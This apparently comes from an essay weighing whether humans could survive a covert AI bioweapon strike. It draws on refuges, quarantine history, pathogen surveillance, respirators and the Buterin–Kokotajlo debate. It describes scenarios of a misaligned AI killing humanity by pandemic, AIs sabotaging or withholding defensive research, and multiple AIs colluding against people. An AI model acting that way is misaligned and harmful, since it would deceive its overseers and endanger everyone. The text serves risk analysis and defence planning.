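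Four human generations take about a century, so a covert strike that was over in months would leave no time for resistance to spread, and most of the benefit in the example above would be lost. The variation that people already had would still help. In the first epidemic, the trait raises survival from 1% to about 1.5%, which in today's population means 124 million survivors instead of 83 million. That gain is small compared with more than eight billion deaths, but if nobody without the trait could survive, there would still be about 41 million survivors, all with the trait.

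Nobody can know beforehand how common such resistance would be. McCallum and colleagues point out that when a disease is new to a species, its members have no acquired immunity and the population has not yet evolved resistance. Some individuals may have genetic variants that evolved for other reasons and happen to protect them. Past epidemics suggest that some usually do, but they don't guarantee it for a disease unlike any that people have faced.

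### Natural epidemics and deliberate ones

Almost all of this evidence comes from diseases that nobody designed. Natural selection favours pathogens that spread to new hosts, and killing every host doesn't help them spread, but an attacker might want to kill every host. The lack of any total epidemic in human history is therefore good evidence that nature rarely or never produces one, but much weaker evidence about what a very capable and hostile intelligence could produce. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes the common concern that advances in biology could let people create agents more dangerous than any in nature, though he too thinks extinction would most plausibly involve factors besides disease.

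The closest thing to a deliberate test was the release of a virus among Australia's rabbits, and the rabbit population survived. It is a weak comparison, though, because the virus was natural and the people who released it had no plan to hunt down every rabbit it missed.

Some lessons still apply because they concern the victims more than the disease. Whatever the source of the infection, people would still live in very different environments and differ from one another. They also have vaccines, antibiotics and an understanding of contagion, which medieval Europeans lacked. But they depend far more on distant farms and power stations. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a warning by the risk researcher Seth Baum that humanity's long record of surviving natural hazards does not reflect such weaknesses in modern civilisation.

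Of these protections, partial immunity might carry over least. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including two Nobel laureates, called for a halt to efforts to create mirror bacteria, synthetic organisms that nobody has made and whose molecules would be mirror images of those in all known life. The scientists warned that such bacteria might evade the immune defences of humans, animals and plants, and that natural checks on microbes might not stop them from spreading. They published a 299-page technical report in support, according to Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*. Ruslan Medzhitov, a Yale immunologist who co-wrote the report, told the American Association of Immunologists (2025) that an accidental loss of control "could be devastating for the entire world".

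The warning led the people who wrote it and their partners to plan international meetings in Paris, Manchester and Singapore, according to Think Global Health, and the US National Academies to begin examining the subject independently. The academies published the proceedings of a workshop, *Mirror Image Biology*, in 2026. In February 2026, the World Health Organization said in its *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* that creating mirror life appeared to offer few foreseeable benefits beyond satisfying curiosity and technical ambition.

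Policy proposals have focused on preventing anyone from creating a mirror organism. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommends an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments by scientists and funders, which could lead to firmer government action. A United Nations University policy brief calls for a global forum to agree on clear red lines well before mirror life becomes feasible. *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (Parker, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) advises governments on how to discuss the danger with the public.

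No one can test the immune response to an organism that does not exist, so the warning is a reasoned prediction and could be too pessimistic. It still shows that although resistance to known diseases usually varies from person to person, this might not be true of every possible disease. If no one had resistance and doctors had no effective treatment, nearly all the survivors would be people the disease never reached.

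## Would isolated communities be spared?

Many of the people an epidemic never reached would probably live in places that few outsiders visit. A remote forest or a polar winter protects people whether or not anyone knows that an epidemic has begun. But an island state with busy airports becomes isolated only when its government closes the border, which it won't do until somebody notices the danger, so secrecy could keep it from acting in time.

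### Who is already cut off

The most isolated people on land belong to uncontacted peoples, Indigenous groups that refuse lasting contact with outsiders. Survival International's *Uncontacted Indigenous Peoples* (2025) counts at least 196 such groups in ten countries. Mongabay's *Report urges full protection of world's 196 uncontacted Indigenous peoples* (2025) lists 188 in South America, six in Asia and two in the Pacific. The total depends partly on the counting method. Each separate group in Brazil counts once, giving 124 there, while Peru's scattered Mashco Piro groups count together as a single people. Survival International, which campaigns for these peoples' rights, also has unconfirmed reports of other groups that could raise the total to 225.

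Researchers are unsure how many people belong to these groups, according to EBSCO's *Uncontacted peoples* (2025). The Mashco Piro, the largest group on the list, number about 750, while some groups have only a few members. If all 196 groups were as large as the Mashco Piro, they would total 147,000 people. A common rough estimate is no more than 10,000, or about 50 per group.

If an attack killed everyone except ten thousand people, or about one person in 830,000, the survivors would prevent human extinction, at least at first, even if they had received no warning.

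It is less certain whether they could continue the species. A group of 50 is far smaller than any of the minimum viable populations discussed earlier. The Akuntsu of Brazil had seven members left when outsiders contacted them in 1995, after gunmen had massacred the rest, and today there are three. The Juma, also survivors of a massacre, have dwindled to three sisters. They married men from another people, and they and their children keep the Juma language and rituals alive. A group with neighbours can therefore last where a lone group of the same size could not. About 26 uncontacted groups live in one region on the border between Brazil and Peru, and the uncontacted Hongana Manyawa of Indonesia number around 500, so some groups would have better prospects than average.

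"Uncontacted" peoples may still have occasional encounters with their neighbours. Isolation has protected them well from common diseases, but it has also left them with little immunity. Survival International estimates that disease typically kills more than 80% of newly contacted peoples in the Brazilian Amazon.

Other isolated communities rely on regular supplies from outside. Pitcairn, a British island in the South Pacific, has about 31 residents, roughly half of them over 60. It can be reached only by ship, and the nearest referral hospital is more than 2,000 kilometres away, according to Griffiths, Walters and Casey (2024), in *COVID-19 preparedness and response in the Pitcairn Islands*. Around a thousand people spend each winter at research stations in Antarctica, and many more are at sea at any time. Station staff and ships' crews have radios, so they would be much better placed than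 an uncontacted group to learn what had happened. They include engineers and sometimes doctors, but few or no children, and they grow almost none of their own food. A polar station might keep its staff alive for months after a catastrophe, but they would eventually have to leave or run out of supplies.

### Quarantine in the Pacific, 1918

The 1918 influenza pandemic shows how much distance and border controls each helped. For *Protective Effect of Maritime Quarantine in South Pacific Jurisdictions, 1918–19 Influenza Pandemic*, McLeod, Baker and colleagues (2008) searched medical journals and government archives for records of how Pacific islands responded and how many people died. Four jurisdictions had a strict maritime quarantine, meaning officials monitored everyone on board a ship for at least a day before letting anyone land. The actual wait was five days in American Samoa and seven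 in the other three. Fiji and Tahiti had only a partial quarantine, which let passengers without symptoms go ashore at once.

| Jurisdiction | Border control | Influenza deaths per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| American Samoa | Strict | 0 |
| Tasmania | Strict | 0.81 |
| Continental Australia | Strict | 2.4 |
| New Caledonia | Strict | Under 10 |
| Fiji | Partial | 52 |
| Tahiti | Partial | 190 |
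| New Zealand | None | 7.4 |
| Guam | None | 45 |
| Nauru | None | 160 |
| Western Samoa | None | 220 |

The two Samoas, neighbouring island groups, are the most striking pair. In 1918 the United States governed American Samoa and New Zealand governed Western Samoa. American Samoa began its quarantine on 23 November. Influenza did not arrive there until 1920, and officials recorded no deaths from it among about 8,000 people. In Western Samoa, between 19% and 22% of the population died, the highest death rate McLeod and colleagues found for any country or territory in the pandemic.

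A steamer from New Zealand, the *Talune*, had brought influenza to Western Samoa. Europeans knew by then how deadly the pandemic was, but influenza did not require quarantine and the military governor had received no special instructions, according to *Pacific island societies destabilised by infectious diseases*. The Public Health Communication Centre reports that New Zealand later apologised for letting the ship dock and acknowledged that the epidemic was preventable.

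Quarantine does not explain all the differences in the table. New Zealand had no systematic border control, yet its death rate was far lower than Fiji's and possibly lower than New Caledonia's. Western Samoa also suffered from food shortages and a lack of medical help. McLeod and colleagues think wealth, crowding and existing immunity may have affected the death rates, but the surviving records are not good enough to separate these causes.

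None of the four strict quarantines kept influenza out for good. It reached continental Australia in January 1919, Tasmania that August, American Samoa in 1920 and New Caledonia in 1921. The delay seems to have helped, because the later outbreaks were less deadly. Tasmania's chief health officer thought the infection was milder than on the mainland, though nobody has established that the virus had weakened. A delay of a few months would not help in this way against a disease that stayed fully lethal. An island would have to keep the disease out until it had died out elsewhere or somebody had developed a treatment.

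Distance without quarantine protected very few people. Influenza reached nearly every part of the South Pacific. McLeod and colleagues identified only one area with no reported arrival between 1918 and 1922, the remote Lau and Yasawa islands of Fiji. Most islands that look isolated on a map received regular shipping.

### Islands and outposts during COVID-19

A century later, governments had better tests and faster communications, but they also had air travel. French Polynesia confirmed its first case the day after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March 2020, according to *Coronavirus*, a study of transmission among Pacific islands. A country that waited for the declaration could be too late to keep the virus out.

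Many islands nevertheless did well during the COVID-19 pandemic. Tuvalu, Nauru and several other small Pacific states reported no community spread until well into 2022. *No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026), a review of which places might best withstand a global catastrophe, reports 64.8 excess deaths per 100,000 people on islands and 194.3 elsewhere. The gap was wider when places were compared by policy. Those that tried to exclude or eliminate the virus had slightly fewer deaths than normal in 2020 and 2021, while the others had 166.5 more per 100,000. Places with easily controlled borders were more likely to choose exclusion, so geography explains some of that gap.

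Western Australia, a state of about 2.7 million people, was able to isolate itself during the pandemic even though it shares a land border with the rest of the country. It kept that border closed when other states relaxed their rules in December 2021. *Pandemic Refuges* (Baum and Adams, 2022) reports that by mid-January 2022 the state had recorded 49 cases per 100,000 people since the start of the pandemic, compared with 8,011 in New South Wales. Western Australia's mines kept exporting iron ore throughout.

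Baum and Adams call this an "open" refuge, one that stays free of significant spread while still trading with the outside world. A "closed" refuge permits no interaction at all. Their other example of an open refuge is China, even though it borders 14 countries by land and the pandemic started there. Outside observers suspected China of under-reporting deaths, but even independent estimates put its infection rate far below that of most large countries.

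Both refuges struggled against Omicron, a more contagious variant that appeared in late 2021. Cases rose in Western Australia shortly before it reopened in March 2022, and China's lockdown of Shanghai was so strict that it caused food shortages. Baum and Adams suggest that only a closed refuge might keep out something that contagious. By the time it reopened, however, Western Australia had vaccinated most of its people and saw less reason to stay isolated. A population that expected almost certain death from infection would tolerate far stricter rules. But a very deadly disease that got past the border might disable the people who run the quarantine.

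Even the smallest outposts were not always safe from COVID-19. It reached a Chilean base in Antarctica in December 2020, and a Belgian research station there had an outbreak about a year later, although its staff had been vaccinated, tested and quarantined. Staff at both stations had access to evacuation and medical care, which would be missing after a global catastrophe. Because people at a station live close together, one infection can also put the whole community at risk, whereas a country can lose a town and still contain an outbreak.

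All these places knew a pandemic was under way, and most had weeks to prepare. Their success is evidence that isolation after a warning can work for a year or two against a contagious natural disease. It does not help estimate how many borders would close in time if the warning came late or not at all.

### Choosing a refuge in advance

Researchers who study global catastrophes call a place a refuge if its isolation or construction protects the people in it. In *The Prioritization of Island Nations as Refuges from Extreme Pandemics*, Boyd and Wilson (2020) compared 20 sovereign island states with more than 250,000 people and no land borders to find which would make the best refuges. They scored each state in nine areas covering its location, population, resources and society. Australia came first, closely followed by New Zealand and then Iceland, with the rest well behind.

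Boyd and Wilson set the population threshold because they were looking for places that could rebuild a technological civilisation, and they thought a larger population would be more likely to succeed. Australia ranked first because of its large surpluses of food and energy, according to the University of Otago, where Wilson works. Tuvalu was too small to be considered, although it later kept COVID-19 out for much longer than Iceland did.

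A second version, *Optimizing Island Refuges against global Catastrophic and Existential Biological Threats* (Boyd and Wilson, 2021), combined 14 international indices into a score between 0 and 1. According to Newswise, these included education, military capability, health security and vulnerability to climate change. Australia scored 0.71, New Zealand 0.64 and Iceland 0.58, with Japan and Cuba next. The scores compare how suitable the countries look as refuges and are not probabilities, so 0.71 does not mean that Australia would have a 71% chance of surviving.

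COVID-19 offers a partial check on the ranking. By 18 January 2022, New Zealand had an estimated 0.6 infections for every 100 people, counting repeat infections, while Iceland had about 73. Iceland had few deaths, and it might have responded very differently to a more lethal disease. But a high score evidently did not mean that a country would keep a disease out. Boyd and Wilson acknowledged in their first paper that they had largely not explored how quickly each government could close its borders when a threat appeared elsewhere. The ranking is therefore a poor guide to what is probably the most important quality a refuge could have in a covert strike.

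The alternative is to build dedicated refuges and keep trained people in them. In a 2015 paper, *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, the philosopher Nick Beckstead doubted that this would add much. Isolated peoples, government bunkers and submarine crews already provide some of the same protection, and an extra refuge would matter only in a catastrophe severe enough to leave few other survivors but not so severe that the refuge fails too.

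The doubt is about the value of additional refuges, and if anything it depends on the view that existing isolation protects people. Permanently staffed refuges would have one advantage over island states against a covert strike, because they could close without anyone first raising the alarm. Baum and Adams are more hopeful about refuges but in practice also tend to prefer ordinary inhabited places, because a country can support outsiders during a catastrophe and help to rebuild afterwards.

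### Survival and the ability to fight back

Australia, New Zealand and Iceland had a combined 30.7 million people in 2020, or about one in 270 of today's world population. If all three closed their borders in time and everyone else died, the surviving population would still be thousands of times larger than any of the survival thresholds discussed earlier. Iceland's population of about 364,000 would exceed those thresholds on its own.

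But the three countries would have lost nearly all their trading partners. Jehn and colleagues write that fuel and medicine quickly become a problem on islands that cannot produce them. They consider Australia the most resilient country across the catastrophes they studied, but think even Australia would need continued trade and cooperation. New Zealand grows plenty of food and makes some of its own nitrogen fertiliser, but it has a small industrial base. Japan has the industry but depends heavily on imports. More isolated countries are less likely to make everything a modern economy needs.

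These judgements are informed opinion, not measurements. Jehn and colleagues compared countries largely by counting how often earlier research named them as resilient or described qualities they have, and they warn against treating the result as a definitive ranking. Boyd co-wrote the review, so it is not fully independent of the island rankings.

Shortages would weaken a surviving state without necessarily destroying it. Some patients would die when their medicines ran out. Tractors would stop without fuel, and engineers would take apart some machines to repair others. But this would take months or years, and a government could ration fuel for farms and power stations. Some islands in Vanuatu and the Solomon Islands might adapt more easily. Jehn and colleagues think these islands could maintain traditional ways of life after a global catastrophe because they produce ample food, though the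 two countries lack the manufacturing to sustain an industrial society alone.

Resistance would depend on an industrial society surviving. A surviving Australia or New Zealand would have scientists, armed forces, ships and working communications. Its government could investigate what had happened, contact other survivors and perhaps act against the AI while the country's supplies lasted. Success would be far from certain, because the government might not realise that an AI was responsible, or might be relying on the same AI for advice, as governments do in AI 2027. The AI could also remain on the country's own computers even if closed borders had kept out infected travellers.

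An uncontacted group would need none of the imports. The Sentinelese, who live alone on an island in the Indian Ocean, showed no sign of harm when a helicopter flew over days after the 2004 tsunami, which killed almost 230,000 people in 14 countries. Such a group could live for generations after a catastrophe without learning of it. But its members could not identify or stop the attacker, so an AI whose only goal was to control the world could ignore them. It would still need to be confident that no industrial state had closed its borders in time.

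## Would people notice in time to protect themselves?

Border closures, masks and vaccines protect people only if somebody raises the alarm first. To leave nobody able to resist, a covert strike has to reach almost everyone before people respond, but each additional person it reaches gives somebody another chance to discover it.

Even if each infection is very unlikely to reveal the attack, many infections together probably will. Suppose each infection has an independent one-in-a-million chance of leading someone to recognise the attack, perhaps through an odd test result or a puzzled doctor. The probability that nobody has noticed after n infections is then about exp(−n/1,000,000). This is 37% after a million infections and below 1% after five million, when only 0.06% of humanity has been infected.

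Assuming that each laboratory has an independent chance of detecting a disease is generous. If every laboratory looks only for diseases it already knows, they may all miss a new one for the same reason. HIV spread for decades before doctors recognised it in the 1980s.

People also have to discover the attack early enough to act. *The Four Pillars*, a 2025 proposal for defending against engineered pandemics by Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who led the biosecurity programme at the funder Open Philanthropy, considers an epidemic that doubles every three days. If nothing slowed it, the epidemic would need 33 doublings, or 99 days, to grow from one person to everyone on Earth. On day 69 it would have infected about 8 million people, or one in a thousand. If people discovered the attack only then, they would still have a month before it reached everyone. That is long enough to close borders and hand out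 existing masks, provided governments believe the warning.

### Defences that improve along with the AI

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, based much of his July 2025 reply to AI 2027 on this difficulty. For the sake of argument, he accepts the scenario's timetable for superhuman AI. He objects that, in the scenario, the leading AI gains enormous powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly as they are today, even though medicine cures cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can turn forests and fields into factories and solar farms by 2030, the second-strongest can fit buildings with sensors, air filters and germ-killing ultraviolet lamps.

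He expects cleaner indoor air to cut the transmission of airborne disease about fourfold. Continuous testing, which would tell people within hours that they were infected, might cut it threefold if they then stayed away from others. Strengthening people's immune systems might cut it by a further factor of 1.5. Multiplied together, these give an 18-fold reduction, and he puts the plausible range at 10 to 20. Sensors that read unfamiliar genetic sequences would also make it hard for a disease to spread around the world unnoticed.

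These numbers are guesses, and multiplying them assumes that nearly everyone has all three protections. Buterin says the protections would stop even measles, but that holds only near the top of his range. Epidemiologists usually put R for measles at 12 to 18 in a population without immunity, so it would still spread after a tenfold reduction. Most diseases are much less contagious, and even a reduction that didn't stop the spread would save many people. When R is 5, less than 1% of the population escapes infection, according to the final-size equation. If cleaner air alone cut R fourfold, to 1.25, about 63% of people, or 5.2 billion, would escape.

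Buterin thinks a biological war with an AI would still be extremely dangerous, and he doesn't promise that humans would win. He admits that his argument about disease doesn't cover mirror life or tiny armed drones, though he doubts that either could give an AI a sudden, clean victory. He puts some of his hope in deterrence, because an AI that already holds a powerful position has a lot to lose and might not attack if there were a high chance of even partial failure. Deterrence would work less well on an AI whose developers were about to shut it down.

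He also attaches three conditions. Local authorities must run physical security, and the attacking AI must not control all of those authorities. The AI must not be able to disable every country's defences at once by hacking. And it must not dominate public information so thoroughly that nobody bothers to prepare. He thinks people can meet the second condition because AI should eventually help programmers find flaws before attackers do. For the third, he wants people to have their own AI systems to check what a more persuasive AI tells them.

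### Who would build the defences?

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, concedes that he expects real events to be "a lot less... clean" than the scenario he co-wrote, and says that he and his colleagues were under pressure to keep it short and simple. He can imagine a messy war instead of one decisive attack. He also agrees that a friendly AI could foil any particular method of attack if it prepared carefully.

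His main objection is that no such AI would be available. He expects the leading companies to have absorbed their rivals or driven them out of business by then. People would be trusting misaligned AIs to build the defences, and those AIs could run many showy defensive projects while neglecting any that would obstruct a takeover.

Abram Demski raises a similar objection in the discussion below Kokotajlo's post. If the best AIs all belong to one coalition, they can fail to produce a crucial defence or produce a poor version of it. Hundreds of AI companies might not help, because they would train their systems with similar methods and data. Demski adds that a superintelligence would probably find a better method of attack than any human could propose, so showing that one method would fail proves little. This is a good reason to distrust a defence designed for a single disease, but a weaker reason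 to distrust an air filter, which removes particles whatever disease they carry.

Tom Davidson replied that an AI that withheld research might be caught. A company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and separately ask human experts for their own list. If the experts had a great idea that the AI left out, that would be some evidence of misalignment, and the company could then train the AI not to hold back. Davidson doubts that a company would go to this much trouble.

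Kokotajlo doubts that it would help much, because people rarely agree on which projects a well-meaning developer would obviously pursue. He thinks OpenAI, for example, does little to prevent power from concentrating in companies like itself, yet few people treat that as proof of bad intentions. Lukas Finnveden objected that a company has far more power over its own AI than a few campaigners have over OpenAI. Kokotajlo conceded that the outcome could differ if everyone at the company distrusted the AI, but he expects the company's leaders to trust it.

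They also disagree about how large a head start would be decisive. Kokotajlo fears that a friendly AI six months behind a misaligned one would lose, because the misaligned AI could think of a strategy the other had missed or sabotage its countermeasures. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the most advanced AI, but he expects that making an AI trustworthy would set a company back by more than that. Davidson thinks a six-month gap would be tolerable, because taking over and building physical defences would both take years.

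Davidson's answer is convincing if the AI has to build robots and factories before it can win. If it can win with one secret strike, six months could be decisive, but whether it can do that is disputed. A rival AI might not be friendly either. Finnveden thinks several misaligned AIs would probably cooperate against humanity and share the gains. Davidson replies that any one of them might do better by exposing the others in return for a reward, and that humans could use legal institutions to make the promised reward credible.

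Kokotajlo accepts that the defences could prevent a single, totally victorious strike if Buterin's three conditions held. He denies that the defences would stop the AI from winning the war that followed. He says France might have a power grid no AI could hack, but it would still have to beat a huge force of robots and drones built in the United States and China.

This argument assumes a very large industrial base to defend the claim that the AI eventually wins. An AI can neglect or sabotage the world's defences only after people have put it in charge of them. An AI that strikes early, with some hidden computers and a few unwitting helpers, would not control them. It would also face weaker defences, something like today's surveillance, masks and vaccines, because nobody would have had time to build most of what Buterin describes.

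### What surveillance can detect

Yudkowsky doubts that defences will arrive first, even if nobody sabotages them. Commenting on Kokotajlo's post before he had read Buterin's essay, he pointed out that even COVID-19 did not lead to massive investment in protection against the next disaster. US disease surveillance partly supports his point. The technology has improved a great deal, but much of the funding was temporary.

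Sewage testing can reveal an infection in a whole town, including among people who feel well. According to The Sick Times' *Wastewater testing is vital for public health* (2026), the National Wastewater Surveillance System had about 1,300 sites in June 2026, covering about 144 million people, or a little over 40% of Americans. When a new COVID-19 variant appeared in the United States in late 2025, researchers found it in the sewage of about 20 states before anyone found it in a patient. Sewage testing was well ahead of ordinary medical testing, but the variant had already spread widely.

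Those researchers were tracking a known virus. The simplest genetic tests use PCR, which detects sequences chosen in advance. Metagenomic sequencing reads whatever genetic material is in a sample, and the Center for Health Security (2026) says it can potentially detect new organisms, including engineered ones. This method has historically been slower and more expensive than PCR, but its cost has fallen.

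SecureBio Detection (2026), a Boston-area early-warning group, reports that its sequencing network found a single case of measles in a sewer system serving more than a million people. At another site, downstream from an international airport, the network found a mumps strain used in foreign vaccines but not in American ones, probably from a recently vaccinated traveller. It has now detected measles 21 times, but nobody knows how many cases it missed, so we can't tell from these detections how reliable it is.

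Even in the network's fastest case, seven days passed between taking the sample and alerting a public health partner. In an epidemic that doubles every three days, infections grow fivefold in a week. A sample taken when 0.1% of the world had been infected would produce a warning when 0.5% had, with just over three weeks left. SecureBio Detection thinks it can cut the delay to five days, and eventually to three with much more investment. It already uses AI models to sort the sequences its software flags, which has reduced the work for human reviewers by about 80%. Buterin and Kokotajlo could both cite this as support, since AI reduces the work of searching but also makes defenders more dependent on it.

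*The Four Pillars* sets a goal of detecting a pathogen when about 0.1% of people are infected, and estimates that a first version of the system would cost less than $100 million a year. In *Scaling Pathogen Detection with Metagenomics*, Grimm proposes that the United States spend up to $100 million a year on a federal sequencing system. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) samples arriving air passengers. CDC (2026) reported in January that more than a million travellers had volunteered.

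Funding for the existing system is less secure. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) says the sewage programme has run entirely on supplemental funds, of which CDC has invested more than $500 million. In June 2026, The Sick Times reported that the programme relied on a patchwork of funding with no dedicated budget line, although Water Online's *National Wastewater Surveillance System Funding Appears Secure For 2026* (2026) had suggested in February that it had escaped a crisis. ASM wants at least $120 million for 2027. The eight state health departments that answered questions from The Sick Times had money or possible ways to continue into 2027, so testing was unlikely to stop everywhere at once.

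A working programme also needs staff and clear warnings. CDC's workforce fell by roughly 28% between late 2024 and May 2026, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Chronic Underinvestment and Recent Disruptions Have Weakened U.S. Public Health System*. Truthout's *CDC Maps Are Downplaying the Current Surge in COVID-19 Infections* reports that the agency raised its maps' threshold for "high" COVID-19 activity by more than 75% between 2024 and 2026. The measurements remained public, but readers who relied on the labels would have seen less cause for concern.

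Surveillance like this can't guarantee an early warning. But a covert strike would have to go unnoticed by every doctor, laboratory and sewage-monitoring programme able to raise a credible alarm, even as infections rose into the tens or hundreds of millions.

### Masks, filters and clean rooms

Some protection works before anyone has identified the disease. *The Four Pillars* starts from the fact that a pathogen must enter the body to cause harm, however cleverly it was designed. Snyder-Beattie therefore recommends protective equipment, clean indoor spaces and early detection, which would keep people alive and industry running while scientists developed medical treatments.

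He compares equipment by its protection factor. A factor of 100 means the wearer breathes in one-hundredth of the particles in the surrounding air.

| Equipment | Protection factor | Cost per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Surgical mask | Under 10 | $0.05–0.10 |
| Disposable N95 mask | 10–100 | $0.50–1 |
| Reusable half-face respirator | 100–1,000 or more | $20–80 |
| Powered respirator | About 10,000 | $600–2,500 |
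| Sealed suit with its own air supply | About 1 million | $2,000–10,000 |

*The Four Pillars* favours the reusable half-face respirator, a rubber-like mask with replaceable filters. The mask can last more than ten years in storage, and its filters can last six months in use. By various estimates, 12 to 45 million Americans would have to leave home to keep power, water and hospitals running. Forty million respirators at $50 each would cost $2 billion. Snyder-Beattie thinks a concerted effort could stockpile 30 million for less than $500 million by the end of 2027.

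If two people in a conversation both wear respirators that filter air 100-fold in each direction, transmission between them should fall 10,000-fold. American workplace rules assign a half-face respirator a protection factor of only 10, to allow for leaks during ordinary work. Two such masks would still reduce transmission 100-fold, and at that point time spent without masks matters more than filter quality. If a tenth of risky contacts happened without masks, R could fall at most tenfold. A tenfold fall would still be enough to end an epidemic of a disease with an R of 5.

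People also need somewhere safe to eat and sleep. For a disease that spreads only between people, keeping apart at home would provide most of the protection. Mirror bacteria might persist in soil and dust, and *The Four Pillars* expresses less confidence that a protection factor of 100 would be enough outdoors in that case. Masking infected people would not protect others from bacteria in the environment. Some reusable respirators have protection factors above 300 or even 1,000, but their wearers would still need clean rooms to return to.

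Such rooms are possible. David Vetter, an American boy born with almost no working immune system, lived in sterile enclosures for 12 years, and hospitals and laboratories routinely run clean rooms. Building enough of them is difficult. Snyder-Beattie wants to know whether ordinary groups could convert a building within two weeks, using existing or stockpiled materials, to keep out 99.9% to 99.999% of germs. He calls household versions speculative and says researchers need to test them.

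His team believes the whole plan could at least halve the risk of the worst biological catastrophes, according to 80,000 Hours. That is the designers' own estimate, and much of the equipment would still have to be bought and stored. But the plan wouldn't have to work everywhere to prevent extinction. Thirty million protected workers would be far more than any of the minimum viable populations discussed earlier, and they would include the people who run the power stations and communications that an organised resistance would need.

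### Vaccines would come later

Scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine less than eleven months later. No vaccine for a new disease had ever arrived so quickly. If work on a vaccine had started on day 69 of the imaginary epidemic above and taken just as long, the vaccine would have been ready almost ten months after the disease had reached everyone. It could have helped only people who had avoided infection through isolation or protective equipment.

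Researchers might go faster in a worse emergency. Testing took up most of the time before COVID-19 vaccines were authorised, since the first volunteer received an experimental dose in mid-March 2020. Governments facing a disease that killed nearly everyone could accept much less testing, at the risk of using a vaccine that was harmful or useless. They would still have to manufacture and deliver the vaccine. At the end of 2021, a year after the first authorisations, only about half of the world's people had received a full initial course. Buterin imagines AI turning a newly discovered pathogen into instructions for adjusting a person's immune system immediately, but nobody has built anything like that.

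The US government has recently proposed more money for some pandemic preparations and cut money for others. CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump* describes a proposal to raise the budget of BARDA, the agency that funds emergency vaccines and drugs, from $1.8 billion in 2026 to $13.7 billion in 2027. In Truthout's *Experts Sound the Alarm*, former CDC official Erin Abramsohn says that states and localities have lost $11.4 billion in pandemic-response money since January 2025, and that the government has cancelled or suspended $2.3 billion in research grants related to COVID-19, vaccines and pandemic preparedness. After a covert strike, money would matter less than whether enough scientists and factory workers survived to make a vaccine, and whether their laboratories had power.

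## Could military and government shelters organise resistance?

In the passage from AI 2027's Race ending that Buterin quotes in his reply, the few people who survive the disease include sailors on submarines and people in bunkers. A submarine crew would be a tiny share of any surviving population, but it would have officers, radios, weapons and long practice at working together, all of which survivors scattered across a city would lack at first. Military and government sites are therefore an obvious place for organised resistance to begin, although governments built most of them for a nuclear war with another state.

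### What the sites are for

Continuity-of-government programmes let a state keep making decisions after an attack on its capital, and many include bunkers. Beckstead, the philosopher who doubted that extra refuges would add much, lists nine countries with such bunkers, including the United States, Russia, France and Britain. The United States spent billions of dollars on its network during the Cold War. Much about it is still secret, so outsiders can't say how many people it would hold. One bunker, under a resort hotel, would have housed Congress, but it closed after a journalist exposed it in the early 1990s. Officials who run the remaining sites have begun to consider pandemic influenza as well as nuclear war.

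Airborne command posts do a similar job for a much shorter time. The U.S. Air Force's *E-4B* fact sheet describes a converted Boeing 747 from which the president and military chiefs could direct American forces if an enemy destroyed command centres on the ground. The aircraft is shielded against the heat of a nuclear explosion and against electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that can damage electronics. It can fly for 12 hours without refuelling, or 72 hours with it, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *E-4 National Airborne Operations Center*. That might cover the opening days of a nuclear war, but not an epidemic, which lasts for months.

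Ballistic-missile submarines carry nuclear weapons and hide at sea so that a country can still retaliate after losing its bases and cities. The U.S. Navy's *Fleet Ballistic Missile Submarines* (2025) lists 14 Ohio-class boats, each with a crew of 159. If all 14 were at sea at once, they would hold 2,226 people.

Switzerland has gone furthest in sheltering ordinary citizens. Beckstead cites reports from around 2011 that its bunkers had room for all 7.6 million residents and a million more.

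| Site | People | Published endurance |
|---|---|---|
| E-4B aircraft (4) | Up to 111 each | 12 hours, or 72 with refuelling |
| Ohio-class submarines (14) | 159 each | 77 days at sea on average |
| Swiss public shelters | About 8.6 million in total | 4.5 months of food |
| Private shelters from one American firm | 8 to 200 adults each | 6 months to 5 years, according to the firm |

Beckstead writes that government and private shelters generally hold no more than about a year's food. Most people would also need a warning before they took shelter. He worries that even a missile alert might not give them enough time to get inside, and a covert strike might come with no alert.

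A submarine crew already at sea could avoid infection without any warning. In the earlier imaginary epidemic, which doubles every three days and reaches everyone on day 99, a submarine that sailed 60 days before the end would have left when about 8,000 people were infected, or one in a million. Its crew would very probably be healthy. They would then have to decide what to do when their food ran low and nobody ashore could tell them whether it was safe to return.

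### The outbreak on the *Theodore Roosevelt*

An infection that gets into a closed military community can spread quickly, as COVID-19 did on the aircraft carrier USS *Theodore Roosevelt*. Kasper, Geibe and colleagues (2020), in *An outbreak of covid-19 on an aircraft carrier*, followed all 4,779 crew members for at least ten weeks. Of these, 1,271 tested positive, more than 1,000 of them within five weeks of the first confirmed case. About three-quarters had no symptoms when they tested positive, and nearly half never developed any. Another 60 people probably had the disease without a positive test. Twenty-three people went to hospital, four needed intensive care, and one died.

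The USS Theodore Roosevelt, one of the world's largest warships, had no COVID-19 test kits at first, according to CIDRAP's *COVID-19 spread freely aboard USS Theodore Roosevelt, report shows*. Its captain, Brett Crozier, asked to move 90% of the crew ashore because they shared sleeping quarters, ate together and worked side by side. According to *Combating an invisible enemy* (Dutton, Rhee and colleagues, 2021), the ship docked in Guam in March 2020 and more than 4,000 people went ashore, while about 800 stayed aboard to guard and run it. The disease killed one member of the crew and kept the ship in port for 55 days. The ship then went back to sea with about 3,000 sailors, temporarily leaving 1,800 behind in quarantine.

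The French aircraft carrier *Charles de Gaulle* had an even wider outbreak that spring, which infected 65% of the people aboard but killed no one. *Investigation of a COVID-19 outbreak on the Charles de Gaulle aircraft carrier* (de Laval, Chaudet and colleagues, 2022) concluded that vague symptoms had delayed the outbreak's detection and that the lack of an isolation ward had made it hard to control. For sailors who said they always kept their distance, the odds of infection were a little over half those for sailors who said they rarely or never did.

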